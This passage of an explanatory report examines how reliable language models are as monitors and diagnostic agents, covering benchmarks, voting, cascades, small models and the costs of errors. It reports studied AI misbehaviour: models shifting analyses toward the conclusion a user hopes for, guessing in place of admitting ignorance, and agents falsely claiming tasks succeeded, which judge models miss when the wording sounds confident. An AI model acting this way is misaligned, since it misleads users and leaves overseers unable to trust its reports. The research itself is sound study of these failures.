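| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 72.1% | 8.1% | 70.6% |

Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis nine times out of ten but finished the required work in fewer than three cases out of ten. Missing examinations were the main cause, since it carried out all the required ones in only 44% of cases. Some of those omissions may be defensible, because another clinician might have chosen different tests. The turn limit explains little of the shortfall. When Fang and colleagues removed it for a sample of 50 cases, Opus 5 went from 34% to 38% and GPT-6 Astra from 28% to 36%.

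Diagnostic accuracy is a poor predictor of the full score. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but passed the complete task in only 3.6%. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, was ten points behind GPT-6 Astra on diagnosis but only one point behind on the complete task. The most expensive models lead, but none is close to reliable enough to work unattended.

Operations teams write similar checklists for alerts. A checklist might require a model to look up the account's recent sign-ins and check whether an engineer had planned a change before closing the alert. A model that skips these checks can still close the right alert by luck or habit and pass an accuracy test. GPT-5 often reached correct answers this way in Wang and colleagues' tests of failure diagnosis.

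Models can also do much worse when they have to ask for information than when they receive it in a written case. DeepSeek V4 Flash diagnosed 64% of cases correctly when it received the patient's details all at once, but only 18% when it had to obtain them in conversation. GPT-5.4 did 13 points better in conversation. An operator who tests models on assembled incident files could therefore pick one that does badly when it has to find the evidence itself.

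### Conclusions that follow the user's wishes

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) changed the answer that the user hoped for, rather than rewording the request without changing its meaning. They generated five years of price data for 50 hospitals with six departments each. In the data, 18 of the hospitals go through a merger, which raises prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and has no effect in the other three departments. The true average rise by the end of the period is about 4.2%.

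Fourteen models analysed the data with code, under three different requests. One asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they did not. Most models answered each request 30 times, and Google's models 15 times. The data and the underlying question never changed, so a sound analyst would have reported the same figure every time. Allen and Peterson measured the pull of the third request for each department as

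shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 4% rise when the prompt is neutral but a 1% rise when the user wants no rise, its shift is 0.75, meaning the estimate moved three-quarters of the way toward the answer the user wanted.

The models that were most accurate under neutral wording tended to shift their estimates the most when the user wanted a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no rise. Newer models were generally both more accurate and easier to sway. The pattern was much the same when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

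Allen and Peterson offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that a capable model knows many defensible ways to analyse the same data, so it can find one that gives the answer the user wants. The second is that training on human approval may also teach models to detect what people hope to hear. The measure accounts for some of the pattern, since a model that finds no effect under neutral wording has no finding to abandon and so looks perfectly stable. The study covers one kind of analysis, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

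A monitoring model may get the same sort of cue from an engineer who writes "probably another false alarm, please confirm" or from standing instructions that stress how busy the security team is. Comparing the model's analyses under a neutral request and two requests that favor opposite conclusions would reveal the problem. Repeating the same request wouldn't, because the estimates moved in the direction the user wanted instead of scattering.

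### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so, and a harness can then pass the case to a person. The guessing rates given earlier for OpenAI's models come from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which Artificial Analysis calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

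GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% comes from a November 2026 test at maximum effort. In late October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differ, so small gaps would mean little, but the rates for these four leading models range from 4% to 59%.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 15% of all questions. One that answers only 40% correctly but guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest gives wrong answers to 6%. The second model leaves far more work for people but misleads them less often. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how valuable a person's time is.

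GPT-6.2 Astra leads Humanity's First Exam but has the highest guessing rate of these four models. It is the steadiest on questions it can answer but among the least likely to acknowledge when it can't answer, so a single reliability ranking would hide one of these facts. AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, and the same model may guess less when it can search the records.

### Random and systematic errors

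Repeated runs help with random errors but not with systematic ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error falls into each category. They used a standard split from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, with a probability *p* of being right, the squared-error version of the formula becomes

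1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The random share of the errors on a set of cases is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving each case. This share is 0 for a model that always solves the same 90% of cases and always fails the rest, and 0.9 for a model with a 90% chance of solving each case.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. They studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' errors were less random than the smaller models' on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

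Arithmetic may explain part of this. On a single case, the random share of a model's error equals *p*, its chance of answering correctly. A model that improves from a 10% to a 50% chance on a hard question makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are random. On easy questions, a strong model gets nearly everything right, except for a handful of cases that it always gets wrong. That would fit Bi and colleagues' result, since GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of their failure cases and mostly missed the same ones each time.

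The counts from *EarthRecord* show a similar pattern for newer models. Corrected for having only three runs, the random share of errors is 10–31% for the six leading models, 25–37% for the next five, and 11% for Qwen 3.7 Flash, the weakest. The ranges overlap and some are based on few errors, but they suggest that errors are most random when a model is capable of a task but does not yet do it reliably. A cheap model in that position benefits most from repeated runs.

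In all the models that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors were more random when the reasoning was longer. This was partly because models think longer about hard questions, but when the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, errors in the longer half were still more random, with about the same accuracy. Turning up the reasoning setting had a smaller, opposite effect in every model except Sonnet 4, making errors slightly less random. If longer alert investigations also have more random errors, a run that is much longer than usual for its type is an easily checked sign that a second run might reach a different verdict.

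Combining several answers reduces randomness at a predictable rate. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* without changing the bias. The method only works while the model is giving advice, such as which server to restart, because an operator can't average the restarts themselves.

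## Ways to make smaller models reliable enough

Operators can make a smaller model more reliable by combining several answers, training the model for the task, preparing its input better, sending doubtful cases to a stronger model, or giving part of the work to a conventional program. Some operators have to use smaller models because law or company policy bars them from sending their data to outside servers.

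### The case for small models

Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, argued for using small models in agents in a 2025 position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the inputs for a tool or summarising a result in a fixed format, and they draw on little of a large model's general knowledge. According to the paper, running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Small models are also easier to retrain, and an agent's own records supply the training data. Belcak and colleagues recommend sorting those records into recurring tasks, training a small model for each, and keeping a large model for open-ended reasoning. They estimated that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three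 open-source agents, but they based this on judgment, not a test.

The paper also sets out the main objections. Larger models understand language better, which may help even on narrow tasks. A company that serves millions of customers keeps its hardware busy, while an operator's own graphics processor may sit idle most of the night. Other critics point to the history of AI, in which general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken hand-built solutions. They argue that work done to compensate for a small model's weaknesses is wasted once a better cheap model comes out.

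### Training for one task

In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small model can improve at diagnosing failures. They used incidents from the OpenRCA collection, recorded in a telecoms system, a bank and an online shop. A program picked out the signals that looked abnormal and listed them in a single prompt. The model then had to identify up to three things: the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. An answer counted only if every requested part was right, with the time correct to within a minute.

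Three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b) got 3.7% to 3.9% of the incidents right, while Claude Opus 5 got 10.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 10.6%. The frontier models were nearly three times as accurate, but the small models cost roughly a hundredth as much. The price per 1,000 incidents was $0.20 to $0.40 for the small models, $28.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $42.10 for Claude Opus 5.

All five scores are very low, partly because the models had to answer from one misleading prompt without looking anything up. In the bank's data, one memory reading rose and fell every five minutes as the software cleared out unused data, and the program flagged it in 97% of the periods when nothing was wrong. The true cause was among the flagged components in 99% of incidents but had the most extreme reading in only 8%.

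Lee and colleagues therefore changed the prompt. They counted how often each signal looked abnormal while the system was healthy, printed that figure beside the signal, and listed the components in order, starting with those whose signals were least often abnormal in healthy operation. This order put the true cause first in two-thirds of the bank's incidents.

The researchers also changed how the model reaches its decision. In 68% of 640 answers from Qwen3-4B, the final choice did not follow from the model's analysis of how the fault had spread. Often the model named the component with the most extreme reading. The researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning, had it finish 16 times from the same point, and paired endings that reached the right answer with endings that didn't. If all 16 were wrong, they gave the model hints until it produced a correct ending, then removed the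 hints before training. Training on these pairs made the correct endings more likely.

The table gives the percentage of incidents with a fully correct answer.

| | Telecoms | Bank | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original prompt | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, both changes | 39.3 | 48.7 | 11.9 | 33.3 |
| OpsAgent, a 14-billion-parameter system trained for diagnosis | 30.0 | 18.5 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
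| RCA-Agent with GPT-5 mini | 14.3 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

The better prompt alone raised Qwen3-4B's average to 20%, so more than half of the gain came from the prompt. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters averaged 26% with the same prompt, so training helped Qwen3-4B at least as much as switching to a model more than three times its size.

Part of the improvement from training was greater consistency. In one incident, the untrained model mentioned the true cause in seven of its eight runs but chose it in only one. The trained model chose it in all eight.

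These results don't show that the small model beats a frontier model, because Lee and colleagues compared the two groups on the original prompt, and Opus 5 and Sol might gain just as much from the better prompt. The trained model is still wrong on more than half of the bank's incidents. It does worst on the shop, where nearly half of the questions involve two faults at once.

The gains also depend on having past incidents from the same system. For each of the three systems, Lee and colleagues trained on 30 to 88 incidents with known causes. When they tested the model trained on the bank's incidents on two sets from an internet provider, it got 10.7% and 6.4% fully right. That was better than a trained competitor with 14 billion parameters (1.6% and 0%), but far below its score at the bank. Similarly, the small model trained to forecast training runs did well only on loss curves.

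Small models may be able to do simple extraction without further training. Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025), in *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, tested eleven open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 149 extracts from German urology notes, which data protection rules keep off cloud services in routine care. The models had to find each tumour diagnosis, give its standard code and find the date of first diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters generally did clearly worse.

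The best small models were about 90% accurate at finding and coding diagnoses, which Lenz and colleagues considered too low for real use. When a model gave a wrong date, it was typically off by more than four years. Size stopped helping beyond about 8 billion parameters on this task, but the study doesn't show that small models equal the best, because it tested no frontier model and used extracts from only 25 patients. Lenz and colleagues trained no models themselves, but one of the eleven they tested, BioMistral, was a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on medical text. It did no better than the original. Training a model on more text from a field is evidently different from training it on the decision itself, as Lee and colleagues did.

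### Software that does part of the work

A harness can compensate for a model's weaknesses by breaking a job into fixed steps, but the benefit may not last. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares data agents, which answer questions about a company's databases, with the general coding agent Codex, running both with three generations of OpenAI model: o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026).

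On TAG-Bench, whose questions combine database queries with general knowledge, the hand-designed agent beat Codex when both used o3, and it used less text. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex was clearly more accurate on both TAG-Bench and a second benchmark of longer analyses. On the second benchmark, switching Codex from o3 to Sol raised its accuracy by more than 35 points and cut its number of steps to about a quarter. The TAG-Bench comparison is a little rough because the hand-designed agent's full code isn't public, so Patel and colleagues rebuilt part of it from its description.

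This supports the critics of small models. A fixed procedure can help a model that plans badly, but it limits one that plans well, and cheap models are getting better at planning. Fixed procedures don't always help weaker models. On RCAtlas, the hand-crafted diagnosis agents did worse than simple harnesses even with GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-ranked model in that test. But the AIDA harness for security alerts worked well even with a small model, perhaps because its designers wrote it to prevent failures they had already observed.

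A harness can also supply local knowledge, which better models still need. More than 60% of Sol's remaining failures came from misunderstanding what the question or the data meant, or from using the wrong table, field or identifier. Patel and colleagues gave Sol 12 sample questions and access to the databases, and had it write notes for its own future use. Notes of about 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a page, cost $1.09 to produce and raised accuracy on new questions by 19 percentage points. A much longer description of the databases, at 162 kilobytes, cost $9.60 and saved the model some searching, but accuracy fell slightly.

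Lee and colleagues' counts of how often each signal looks abnormal are also local knowledge, which no model, however large, could have learned from its general training. An operator might pay for a frontier model to write such notes once and then give them to a cheap model for daily use, although Patel and colleagues tested the notes only with Sol.

### Repeating the task and voting

Suppose a model has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to escalate an alert, and gets it right with probability *p* on each of five independent runs. The majority is right if three, four or five of the runs are. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose which three runs are right, and each has probability p³(1 − p)². Adding the corresponding terms for four and five gives

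P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a model has probability *p* of being right on each of five independent runs, a majority vote is right when three, four or five runs are right. When *p* is 0.8, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the vote is right 94% of the time. When *p* is 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives more often, whether or not it is right. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer that comes up in 40% of runs can still win if the wrong runs are spread across different answers.

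The relevant *p* is the model's chance of being right on the particular case, not its average over a test. A model that is always right on two-thirds of cases and has a 40% chance on each of the others averages 80%, as in the first example. But a vote of five lowers that to 77%, because voting can't improve accuracy on the easy cases and reduces it on the hard ones.

Voting over repeated runs of the same model may do little to improve reliability, because the model can repeat its mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models make accept-or-reject decisions on four tasks: judging whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was right, whether a program worked, and whether a statement was true or a common misconception. A model that made a mistake on one run nearly always made it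 again on the next. A vote of three runs of the same model reduced the expected loss, a weighted sum of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, by an average of 0.001. Closing or escalating an alert is the same kind of decision, and a majority vote over three investigations did not help GPT-4.1 on ALERT-BENCH either.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason before answering.

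MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the current position of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy for the whole puzzle, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats each call until one reply is *k* votes ahead of every other.

The chance that the right reply wins is easy to derive if it has only one rival. Suppose the right reply wins after *w* wrong votes, so there are w + k right ones. That sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong reply wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The ratio between the two is p^k to (1 − p)^k, whatever *w* is, so

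P(right reply wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

MAKER accepted a move once it led by three votes. If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move. The chance of a flawless million-move run is then 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of completing even 10,000 moves without an error would be below 0.01%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

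The system also threw away any reply that was very long or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong about one time in ten, and they tended to be wrong on the same moves, which can make a wrong answer win the vote. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two independent runs shared no errors, but one move in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting.

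The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move of the models tested, but it was projected to cost far more than GPT-4.1 mini with more votes. Models other than the best can be reliable on this task.

Few monitoring tasks meet the puzzle's conditions. Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, so a program can count identical replies as votes. The model needs no information beyond the position of the disks, and people had already supplied the strategy. The steps also have to be tiny, because if one call covered many moves, fully correct replies would be rare and the votes would hardly ever match. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 23,000, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

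Voting on each step across repeated runs suits narrower parts of the job, such as copying a figure from a log entry into a record or checking one event against one rule. It is less suited to open-ended investigation. When GPT-6 Luna traced the shop's refused connection to the inventory service, nobody could have listed its 31 queries in advance. At most points, several different queries would have been useful, so the votes would have been split among them. Even if the runs had agreed, they might have wrongly identified the cart as the cause.

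### Different models, the same mistakes

Several different models might correct mistakes that a single model would repeat, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes, which they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. An operator who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

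Voting across models can do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and outvoted those that were right. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote of three models beat its best member in only about 10% of combinations. This is partly because the weaker models' votes count as much as the strongest model's.

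Shared errors limit what extra voters can add. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the limit as an effective number of independent voters. If *n* voters have a correlation of γ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Li and Hai measured a different kind of correlation, between the hidden scores they assume lie behind each accept-or-reject decision. It was about 0.6 for open models from different families. In a simplified version of their model, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote would still be wrong about 14% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters. If the voters were independent, the error rate would fall to zero.

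*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit on the accuracy of combined models that requires no assumptions about correlation. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same cases, and those cases make up a share β of the total, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, about 5%. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the shared failure rate was about 13%. Even a careful statistical model fitted to pairwise measures of agreement predicted less than half of the shared failures in mathematics.

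Before building anything, an operator can measure β, the share of incidents that every model gets wrong, by running the candidate models on past incidents with known causes. If the best model gets 90% right and all of them fail on the same 8%, combining them can add at most 2 percentage points.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find the better combinations of models without testing every pair on every task. They measured how similar 38 models' answers to open-ended questions were by compressing the text, since two texts with similar patterns compress well together. On ten other benchmarks, the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The link was modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected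 by chance.

The number of votes needed to raise an alarm can also be chosen to suit the cost of each error. Suppose three independent models each miss 20% of real events and flag 10% of harmless ones. A majority vote has a miss rate of 10.4% and a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Raising an alarm when any one model does cuts misses to 0.8% but raises false alarms to 27%. Shared errors make both rules less effective than this. Even so, Li and Hai reduced expected loss by 16% compared with majority voting by choosing the number of votes this way, and most of that gain didn't require information about correlations.

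### Passing doubtful cases upward

In a *cascade*, a cheap model handles every case and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model. If it passes on a share *e* of the cases, then

- cost per case = cheap model's cost + e × strong model's cost
- accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on the cases it keeps + e × strong model's accuracy on the rest

At the costs recorded for Codex on RCAtlas, passing 30% of cases from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $0.054 per case, a little over a third of the cost of using Sol for every case.

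Accuracy depends on which cases the smaller model sends to the stronger one. Suppose the smaller model is right on 80% of cases and sends 30% of them to the stronger model, which is right on 95% of the cases it receives.

| Share of the cheap model's errors that it passes on | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% (no better than chance) | 84.5% |
| 75% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 98.5% |

With perfect selection, the cascade beats the strong model alone, because the cheap model keeps only the cases it gets right. If selection is no better than chance, the cascade's accuracy is a weighted average of the two models' accuracies, as Chen also proves in general. Real cascades will do somewhat worse than the figures in the table, because the strong model is more likely to fail on cases the cheap model gets wrong.

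Choosing a model before seeing any answer is harder still. Chen tested four programs that read each question and picked one of 15 models to answer it. The best single model was right on about 92% of the questions, and picking the right model every time would have raised that to about 97%. None of the four programs measurably improved on the best single model. One of them, GPT-5 mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

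*Abstention* works like a cascade that ends with a person, who takes the cases the model declines to answer. Both methods need a way to tell when the smaller model is probably wrong. The model's stated confidence is often a weak signal, as Rabanser and colleagues found on customer service tasks. A model that tends to guess when it doesn't know the answer would also hand over too few cases.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another possible sign of error. DeepSeek Flash gave mixed results on 49 *EarthRecord* questions. If a harness sent those questions to a stronger model, DeepSeek would be right on at least 87% of the questions it kept, up from 81% overall. The remaining errors are systematic, so extra runs wouldn't reveal them. On accept-or-reject decisions like those Li and Hai tested, nearly all errors are systematic, so checking for disagreement would catch very few of them.

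Signs that a case needs escalating are more dependable when they don't come from the model's own judgment. MAKER discarded overlong replies, and a harness could use the same test to escalate cases. In alert triage, it could escalate every alert for which the model's searches found nothing. Many of those alerts would be harmless, but the rule doesn't rely on the model noticing its own mistake.

### Detectors that aren't language models

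Some monitoring decisions don't need a language model. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success when they have failed. For example, a customer service agent might tell a traveller that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. In 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, Advani found 616 false reports of success, about a third of all failures.

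Agents sometimes report that they finished a task when they didn't. The usual way to catch these false reports is to have another language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent finished. Advani compared five such judges with a small boosted-trees classifier based only on which words and word pairs appear in the agent's closing message. When each flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false reports and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, and a judge took about four seconds.

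That comparison exaggerates the gap. False reports made up half of the runs the classifier flagged and 58% of those the judge flagged. On the same set of runs, the judge would therefore also have caught more false reports, so the two must have been tested on sets with different proportions of them. The figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false reports, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Flagging 10% of a set like the judge's can catch at most about 22% of the false reports, however good the judge is.

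A fairer measure is the chance of rating a random false report as more suspicious than a random genuine success, because it doesn't depend on how common false reports are. Guessing would score 0.50. The classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training and no judge scored above 0.65, so the classifier is still clearly better, though not five times better.

The judges rated runs that ended with confident phrases like "successfully updated" as more complete, whether or not the agent had changed anything, and this seems to be why they failed. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. All five judges are older models, and current ones may make this mistake less often.

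The classifier has a different weakness, which is that it learns the vocabulary of one setting. Its score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. For a similar classifier, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting brought the score back to about 0.8. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in confident language changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

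Conventional methods can match language models when the same decision recurs and past examples have known outcomes, as in predicting failed training runs. They do badly when the evidence differs each time, as in diagnosing the failures in RCAtlas. An operator needs neither conventional methods nor a language model to check an agent's claim that it issued a refund if the operator can look up the refund in the database.

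## What missed events and false alarms cost

A missed event results in damage, and a false alarm takes up staff time. The total damage and staff time depend on the model's error rates, how many events are real, and how much damage or work each mistake causes. Real problems are usually rare, so even a very accurate model can raise mostly false alarms.

### Precision when real events are rare

Suppose a model reads 10,000 events a day, 10 of which are real problems, and correctly judges 99% of the real problems and 99% of the harmless events. On average, it catches 9.9 real problems a day and raises about 100 false alarms from the 9,990 harmless events. Its precision is about 9%, because only 9.9 of the roughly 110 events it flags are real problems.

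For the general formula, let *b* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Real events that the model flags make up a share b(1 − m) of all events, and harmless events that it flags make up (1 − b)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
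| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 91% |

Catching more of the real events hardly improves precision. At a 1% false alarm rate, cutting the miss rate from 1% to zero raises precision from 9.0% to 9.1%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to intrusion detection software. The example was a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion recorded in ten of those records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained more than twenty years later.

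Axelsson had to guess the base rate, but Yang, Chen and colleagues have since measured it in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts that the security team at an American supercomputing centre received over four years. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. About half of all the alerts came from rules that had fired correctly on harmless activity. The centre suffered only 11 successful attacks in that period, and four of them could not have been caught by any model reading the network alerts.

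Benchmarks contain far more attacks than that. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts came from an attack. The AIDA harness missed 3.1% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of about 1%, which gave it a precision of about 95%. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%. At its alert volumes, the supercomputing centre would get between 240 and 1,340 false alarms a day. AIDA's false alarm rate would surely differ on another network, but it would have to be about 2,000 times lower to match the benchmark's precision.

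A low miss rate can also be misleading without the false alarm rate. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of spotting money laundering in simulated bank transfers, gpt-oss-120b caught 1,062 of 1,251 illicit transfers (85%), while a conventional statistical method caught 711. But the language model also flagged 2,168 of the 2,502 harmless transfers (87%), compared with 127 for the statistical method. Because the language model flagged harmless transfers about as often as illicit ones, its flags did not help tell them apart.

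### The daily cost of a monitor

To compare monitors that make different mistakes, an operator can put a price on each kind and add the cost of running the model:

daily cost = real events × miss rate × cost of a miss
+ harmless events × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm
+ all events × running cost per event

A more expensive model is worth using if it reduces the combined cost of missed events and false alarms by more than it adds to running costs. For example, two models could each monitor the same 10,000 events a day. The cheaper model misses 10% of real events and flags 1% of harmless ones, at $0.01 per event. The more expensive model misses 1% and flags 0.1%, at $0.15 per event. These running costs are close to what GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol cost per case on RCAtlas, but the error rates and the costs of misses and false alarms are invented. The first job is monitoring an online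 checkout, where a miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $20 of an engineer's time. The second is detecting slow web pages, where a miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $2.

| Daily cost | Checkout: cheap | Checkout: dear | Slow pages: cheap | Slow pages: dear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | $5 |
| False alarms | $2,000 | $200 | $200 | $20 |
| Running the model | $100 | $1,500 | $100 | $1,500 |
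| Total | $7,100 | $2,200 | $350 | $1,525 |

The more expensive model saves $4,900 a day on the checkout. It would save money there even if misses cost nothing, because it cuts the cost of false alarms by $1,800 and adds only $1,400 in running costs. On the slow pages it loses nearly $1,200 a day, and it would save money only if each miss cost more than about $1,360.

When misses are very rare and very expensive, the formula still works, but nobody can estimate its inputs with confidence. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security teams, uses $10.22 million as the cost of a breach. At that cost, an extra $1,400 a day would be worth paying if it prevented one breach every 20 years, but no operator could learn from experience whether a model does that.

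Often one monitor misses less and another raises fewer false alarms. The one that misses less is cheaper, leaving running costs aside, if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − b) / b] × (extra false alarm rate / reduction in miss rate)

The factor (1 − b)/b is 1 when half of all events are real, 49 when 2% are and 999 when 0.1% are. A monitor that is worth using on a balanced test can therefore stop being worth using in service, where real events are rarer. *The More the Better?* (2026) found this when comparing a team of AI agents with a single agent at checking financial memos. On the test memos, the team was worth using if a missed defect cost about as much as a false alarm (0.4 to 1.3 times as much). If only 1% to 5% of the items had defects, a miss would have to cost roughly 10 to 60 times more than that for the team to be worth using.

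*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used models to check warnings from a program that scans a company's code for bugs. The best method removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. A developer needs 10 to 20 minutes to check each warning, while the most expensive model cost $0.12 per warning, so even that model is clearly worth using.

In one test, language models saved almost nothing by routing IT support tickets. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of leaving a ticket to a person at 1 unit and the cost of sending it to the wrong team at 5, so a model should act only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Seven of eight model set-ups did not reach that level on any of 1,000 tickets. The eighth, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, reached it on 19 tickets, routed them all correctly,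 and cut the total cost by 1.9%.

Models that look equally accurate can also need different amounts of human review. In their study of long agent runs, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which two systems were 0.3 points apart in accuracy. People had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to bring the final results up to the same standard, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

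### A filter that closes attacks along with false alarms

A language model can also screen a detector's alerts before an analyst sees them. The filter can remove false alarms, but it can't recover attacks the detector missed, and it adds a miss whenever it discards an alert about a real attack.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured both effects in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Software combined weak warning signs about the same person, machine or service into fused alerts, and a model then closed each alert or passed it on. In the main test, the fused alerts covered 39 of 73 attacks. The table shows how many attacks still had at least one open alert after filtering. The "restricted" filter could close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

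| Filter | Attacks reaching analysts | False alarms a day | Precision | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (53%) | 32.7 | 57% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 (30%) | 2.7 | 88% | $0.20 |
| Flash-Lite, restricted | 28 (38%) | 7.3 | 80% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 (37%) | 3.3 | 88% | $1.99 |
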